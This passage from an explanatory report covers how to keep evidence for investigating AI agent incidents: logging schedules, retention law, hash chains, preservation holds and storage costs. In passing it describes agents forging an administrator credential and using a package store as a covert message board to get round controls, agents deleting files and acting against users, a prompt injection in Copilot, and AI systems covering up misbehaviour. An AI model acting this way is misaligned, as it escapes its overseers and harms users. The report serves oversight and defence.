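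| Tool definitions and versions | They determine what the agent can try and what text it gets back |
| Environment image | The agent may act on any file or program in its sandbox |
| External responses | Websites change, and the investigator can't safely contact them again |

AISI published its system prompt and a redacted copy of the edited summary, so outsiders can inspect the changes. They can't easily repeat the experiment, because Mythos 5 with its filters off isn't commercially available.

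Saved external responses are enough only while the rerun agent makes the same requests as the original. Once it asks for a page the original agent never opened, something has to supply a plausible reply, as AISI's simulator did. An investigator can test such a simulator by giving it the requests from the original run and comparing its replies with the real ones.

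## What must be kept: retention rules, proposals and costs

AISI could re-run its agent because it had saved the transcripts and still had access to the model. Microsoft had much less evidence in 2023, when it investigated how intruders had obtained one of its signing keys. The intruders were people, but the case shows how missing logs can defeat a cloud investigation, and it led to changes in what cloud customers can see.

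### The Storm-0558 key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. To open a mailbox, a program has to present a token that Microsoft's identity system has signed with a secret key. Storm-0558 had one of these keys, created in 2016, and used it to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to open government and business mailboxes too.

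The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a premium log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for it. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had got the key, including an insider and a quantum computer. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had stolen it, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

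Microsoft had meanwhile offered an answer in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that a snapshot of the system's memory, called a crash dump, had contained the key, and that the group had probably reached the snapshot through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself, "due to log retention policies", so it couldn't test this theory against them. It later acknowledged that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the public account until March 2024, after the theory had been taken as a finding for six months.

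The group had access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft discovered the forged tokens in June 2023. If the theft took place during that intrusion, detection came 22 to 26 months later. The logs would have had to be kept for that long, plus the time needed to order their preservation. Short retention also made it harder to establish when the email intrusion began. Microsoft gave the date as 15 May, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, before the period covered by logs kept for 30 days.

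The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep the logs for the key's active life plus at least two years, or ten years for some valuable types. For ordinary business data, it wanted providers to log every access, including by their own staff, and to give customers at least six months of these logs for free. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced more kinds of log for standard customers and an increase in their default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Logs kept for 180 days would have outlasted the delay in the Medicare case, but not the delay of about two years in Microsoft's own case.

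### What the law requires

Current laws do more to make AI companies report incidents than to make them keep the evidence.

| Rule | Applies from | Evidence to keep | Deadline for reporting | Agents inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, for at least six months | None | Mostly exempt |
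| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, the same dates | No set period | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Mostly exempt |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for five years | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Covered, for a narrow set of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No set period for transcripts | 72 hours | Covered, much as in California |
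| US memorandum M-21-31 | August 2021 | Most logs of federal agencies, for 30 months; full network captures, for 72 hours | Agencies share logs with investigators on request | Only where a laboratory runs systems for an agency |

The AI Act's log rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses it. Each has to keep only the logs under its control, for at least six months, though data protection law can override that minimum. For most of these systems, Article 12 specifies what the log is for but not what it must contain, so an operator could probably comply with a log that omitted an agent's reasoning and most details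 of its commands.

After a serious incident, Article 73 prohibits the provider from altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This rule protects the system itself, but not the victim's logs or a sandbox that the operator's software has already deleted.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026. Even when the duties apply, most of the incidents described so far will fall outside them. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI would probably argue that the exemption covered its hacking test, because it had never intended the agents to leave the test environment. The duties would not cover the delivery company's agent either, because tidying up documents is not a high-risk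 use.

The EU separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for a root cause analysis without specifying what information it should use. Companies that sign the final code agree to keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years, but some logs may already have expired by the time anyone notices the incident. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still in research before their release, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

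SB 53 covers more of what happens inside laboratories. It applies to developers of the largest models whether or not they have released them, and the biggest companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But most categories of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on that category.

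In 2025 the New York legislature passed a stronger rule on evidence, which would have made developers keep records of their safety tests, in enough detail for others to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Negotiated amendments then replaced much of the text with wording based on California's. Neither version sets a period for keeping the transcripts of ordinary runs.

M-21-31 requires agencies to keep logs for longer than any other rule in the table, with 12 months in searchable storage and 18 more in cheaper archives. Those 30 months would have covered even the 26-month estimate in the Storm-0558 case. But the memorandum applies only to federal agencies, and its lists of log types, drawn up in 2021, don't include prompts or a model's reasoning. A rule that the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed in 2024 comes closer to what investigators need. It would require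 critical infrastructure operators that report an incident to preserve the relevant logs and forensic copies for two years.

So none of these laws clearly required OpenAI to keep the transcripts that made the reconstruction of its July test possible.

### Proposals for better evidence

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records needed to test each one. The cause may be in the system (for example, its training), in the context (such as a planted instruction) or in how the agent handled the task. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise that the instructions were untrustworthy or had recognised this and obeyed anyway. Only the full prompts and the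 model's reasoning could help determine which had happened, and the answer affects which repair is likely to work.

They therefore want developers and operators to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other part of the agent, along with the state of each tool before, during and after its use. In the furniture shop case, lists of the folder's contents saved before and after the script ran would have revealed the 300 missing files, even though the script printed only "done".

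Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend if they need to investigate, with longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time of keeping data for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a violation. An extension only helps if someone notices the problem within the default period. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to document the Medicare breach. Under a 30-day rule, the transcript could have been deleted before anyone knew to keep it.

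A consensus document from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors, lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during a run and afterwards. Developers would build logs that include rejected plans and the influence of retrieved documents, and the organisations using the agents would protect those logs. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system would keep the records consistent. This division of work is useful, but the principle doesn't include a retention period.

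Another of the ten principles advises cloud platforms to clear a session's memory and files when the session ends. This improves security because the next agent can't pick up leftover credentials or planted instructions. But it also destroys the evidence, so an operator who wants to follow both principles has to export the files after the agent stops and before the platform clears them.

METR published its proposal for outside investigations on 28 July 2026, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It also wants the researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. One way to do this is an ablation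 test, in which the developer leaves out part of the training data and checks whether the behaviour changes. The test requires the training data and a detailed record of how the developer used it. The laws in the table don't require anyone to keep either for investigators. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

Independent investigators still need surviving records. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed 20 organisations about the intrusion but could not recover logs that Microsoft no longer had. The board concluded publicly that it "should never have happened", which is blunter than anything METR's researchers wrote about OpenAI. The US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

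### A schedule of evidence

A six-month minimum is longer than most default settings, but recent detection delays have been almost that long. In mid-October, OpenAI was still publishing cases that dated mostly from May and June. If a victim learned on 16 October of something an agent did on 1 May, the detection delay would be 168 days. Another 30 days to identify the right systems and stop deletion would bring the total to 198 days, more than six months. Twelve months would leave a reasonable margin, which is the reason for the 12-month periods in the following table. The period for signing keys is the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendation. The other periods are judgements that weigh a record's size against its likely use. Model weights get two years so that investigators can still run the model after a late discovery.

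| Record | Holder | When to capture it | Minimum period | Protection against alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, with a time and number for every action | Operator | As each action happens | 12 months | Hash chain, with a copy in a separate account |
| Exact text of each model request, with settings and model version | Operator; model provider for the parts it adds | When the request is sent | 12 months | Hash chain and encryption |
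| Programs started, files opened, connections made | Operator | During the run, from outside the container | 12 months | The sensor can add entries but not change them |
| Files changed in the sandbox, including downloaded scripts | Operator | After the agent stops, before deletion | 30 days | Digest in the transcript |
| Full network capture | Operator | During the run | 7 days | Digest in the transcript |
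| Control-plane and data-plane logs | Each account's owner | As each request arrives | 12 months | Append-only storage |
| Harness code, tool definitions and container image | Operator | At each new version | 12 months after the last run | Signed digest |
| Model weights and serving software | Model provider | At first use | 2 years after last use | Encrypted copy, separate from the running service |
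| Access to signing keys | Cloud provider | At each access | The key's active life plus 2 years | Append-only storage |

The sensor's records improve coverage, and the exact requests mainly improve fidelity. To re-run the agent, investigators would need the software versions, the model weights and saved responses from outside services. An operator could keep the sandbox's files longer for high-risk runs, such as tests of hacking ability.

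This schedule deliberately keeps small records longer than large ones. Operators can afford to store the small records for a year and use them to find out that something happened. The large records last only long enough for a quick response, so an investigation that starts late would have the commands and connections but often not the script itself.

### Making alteration visible

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted before a set date. In AWS's strictest mode, even the account's main administrator can't shorten that period, so an agent with stolen administrator credentials can't delete the protected logs. This doesn't show that the entries were true when they arrived, or that the logging program sent everything.

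A hash chain reveals changes even in ordinary storage. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry's code also includes the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where eₙ is the text of entry n, hₙ is its code, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts. If someone edits entry 50 of 100, h₅₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later code that depends on it.

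An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate those codes. An ordinary laptop could do this for all 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's timeline in less than a second. An intruder can also delete the last ten of 100 entries, because the first 90 still form a valid chain. Regularly sending the latest code to another organisation protects against both. If the delivery company sent its code to an outside service every minute, an intruder could rewrite at most the last minute of the log without leaving a mismatch. The outside service would learn nothing about the log's contents.

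None of this helps if the agent writes a false entry, because the chain protects false entries from alteration just as it does true ones. The recorder therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, ideally on a different machine and in a different cloud account, with a credential that can only add entries. Having the recorder share an administrator system with the agent's network would be risky, since OpenAI's agents forged an administrator credential. In a post of 6 October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up their misbehaviour.

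Capturing records outside the agent's reach doesn't stop the operator's staff from altering them. In a dispute between the operator and a victim, someone neither side controls needs to hold a copy of the records, or at least the codes.

An operator can also arrange the codes as a tree, in which each code combines the two below it. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the operator then needs to disclose only that entry and 20 codes, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If OpenAI had lodged the top code with an outsider in June, it could have given Services Australia the entries about its portal, with proof that they came from the log as it stood then, without revealing anything else about the run.

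### Records that reveal gaps

An investigator often can't tell whether an empty stretch of log means that nothing happened or that entries are missing. Operators can reduce this problem by including in each record a little information about the others. For example, if the program that carries out tool calls numbers them, and the transcript of run-88 has calls 1 to 16 and 19 to 40, the investigator knows that two calls are missing and roughly when they occurred.

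Counts can also reveal missing log entries inside a sandbox. Suppose a sensor reports every ten seconds how many programs have started so far. It reports 12 at 10:03:00 and 15 at 10:03:10, but the detailed log contains only one start in between. Two entries are missing, and the investigator can search other records for those ten seconds. If the reports stop arriving while the container is still running, the investigator needs to explain that too.

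*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies a related idea to permissions. One component decides whether an agent may take each action, and separate controls for the network, identities, machines and data enforce the decision. A single record links the decision to what each control did. Whenever an agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives fewer permissions than the first. Tallam argues that even incomplete records can therefore narrow down what could have happened. If the surviving record shows that the delivery company's agent had permission only to read the shop's files, the agent can't have used that permission to delete them, even if other entries are missing.

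This argument fails once an agent finds a route around the controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package store as a message board. Tallam's tests support the design within its own assumptions. Investigators could reconstruct the evidence in every trial, and each decision took only a few millionths of a second. Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to later work.

### Stopping deletion

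Even a good retention schedule eventually deletes everything, so investigators need a way to suspend it. A preservation order requires everyone who may hold relevant records to stop deleting them. Lawyers use "litigation holds" to do this when they expect a lawsuit. A preservation request from US police or prosecutors lasts 90 days, and they can renew it for another 90. A private company that finds a suspicious entry in its log has no such power to make others keep their records.

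For incidents involving agents, operators could accept the duty in their contracts with customers and cloud providers, or a law could impose it. In the case of the salary files, it might work like this:

1. The shop stops deletion of its own logs and backups for the period around the incident.
2. It sends the delivery company and AWS a notice with the account numbers, the role, the access key ID, and the start and end times with their time zone.
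3. The delivery company places a hold on the transcript of run-88 and on any other run that could have used the same credential. It also keeps the harness version and container image.
4. The delivery company passes the notice to the model provider, which holds its copies of the requests and makes sure that it doesn't discard that version of the model.
5. Each company confirms in writing what it has kept and what had already expired.
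6. They review the hold every 90 days and release whatever the investigation doesn't need.

The confirmation in step 5 prevents a later dispute over whether a record expired routinely or disappeared after the notice. The hold also has to cover operations that people may not think of as deletion, such as autoscalers removing machines, log files rotating, and responders reinstalling compromised systems. The companies still need to replace exposed credentials urgently, but they can keep the old credentials' identifiers and history.

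The notice goes out before anyone has established what happened, so a malicious or careless sender could make companies store large amounts of data. Limiting each notice to named accounts and a few hours would keep the cost low.

### What the storage costs

Suppose an operator runs an agent 10,000 times a day. In each run, the model and its tools produce 50,000 tokens of text over 100 turns, which is about 200 KB at four bytes per token. Saving the full text of every model request takes much more space, because the harness resends the growing conversation each time. If the conversation grows evenly, the average request is about 100 KB, so 100 requests come to 10 MB. Each run also changes 500 MB of files on a 20 GB disk and sends or receives 1 GB over the network. The table uses a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month and uncompressed sizes.

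| Record | Size per run | Total if kept for a year | Monthly cost at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, storing each piece of text once | 200 KB | 730 GB | $15 |
| Full text of every model request | 10 MB | 36.5 TB | $730 |
| Changed files | 500 MB | 1.8 PB | $36,500 |
| Network capture | 1 GB | 3.65 PB | $73,000 |
| Complete disk image | 20 GB | 73 PB | $1.46 million |

A disk image takes up 100,000 times as much space as the transcript. Most of it is also redundant, because all the runs start from the same container image. The operator can save that image once and add the changed files for each run. Keeping the first two rows for a year, the changed files for 30 days and the network captures for seven would cost

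$15 + $730 + $3,000 + $1,400 ≈ $5,100 a month

or about 1.7 cents per run. Memory snapshots every few seconds would add to this, as would agents that run for days.

The model is cheap to store. One with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB and would cost $40 a month. Running it again would also require suitable hardware and the old serving software, which are much harder to maintain.

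Searching the records can cost far more than keeping them. Storing the 50 petabytes in OpenAI's review at the same price would cost about $1 million a month, compared with roughly $15 million a month for the review. Good indexing by time, run and outside address would therefore save more than deleting transcripts early.

### The case for deleting

Agents' transcripts can contain medical questions, private emails and other people's files. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The possibility that an agent did something that needs investigating is a weak reason to keep everyone's conversations for years. Some of the people in those records may never have dealt with the operator, such as those who wrote to a customer whose mailbox the agent read.

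Preservation orders can be broad. In May 2025 a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the general duty to keep new data ended that September. An order limited to certain agent runs and a few hours would affect far fewer people.

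Some customers choose a model provider because its contract promises not to keep their data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible under such a contract, and suggest strict rules on who can have one. Alternatively, the customer could keep its own encrypted transcripts and produce them after an incident. The provider would then hold almost nothing, but investigators would depend on a customer who may have caused the harm.

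A complete transcript may also reveal legitimate company secrets, such as system prompts, unreleased products or, in OpenAI's case, how it trains its models. This is a good reason to control who can read the records but a weaker reason to delete them, since the company can keep them on its own systems. The tree of codes also lets an operator disclose part of a log with proof.

The strongest practical objection to keeping transcripts may be that they contain credentials. Agents print passwords and keys into them, so a year of transcripts from thousands of runs would attract thieves. If Microsoft's theory was right, Storm-0558 got its key from a crash dump, which is the same kind of diagnostic record. Microsoft also admitted that its credential-scanning tools had limitations.

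Operators can replace each recognised credential with a code calculated using a separate secret key. The same credential gets the same code in every log that uses that key, so investigators can match it across logs without being able to log in with it. But the software would miss encoded credentials like those in Hugging Face's logs, so operators should also encrypt the whole transcript, require two people to approve access, and make credentials expire quickly.

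Encryption also lets an operator combine append-only storage with deletion. The operator encrypts each run with a separate key and calculates the hash chain from the encrypted text. When it no longer has a reason to keep a run, it destroys that run's key. The contents become unreadable, but the chain still shows that no one has altered the surrounding records. This may not count as erasure under every privacy law, and once the key is gone, an investigator can learn only that a run took place.
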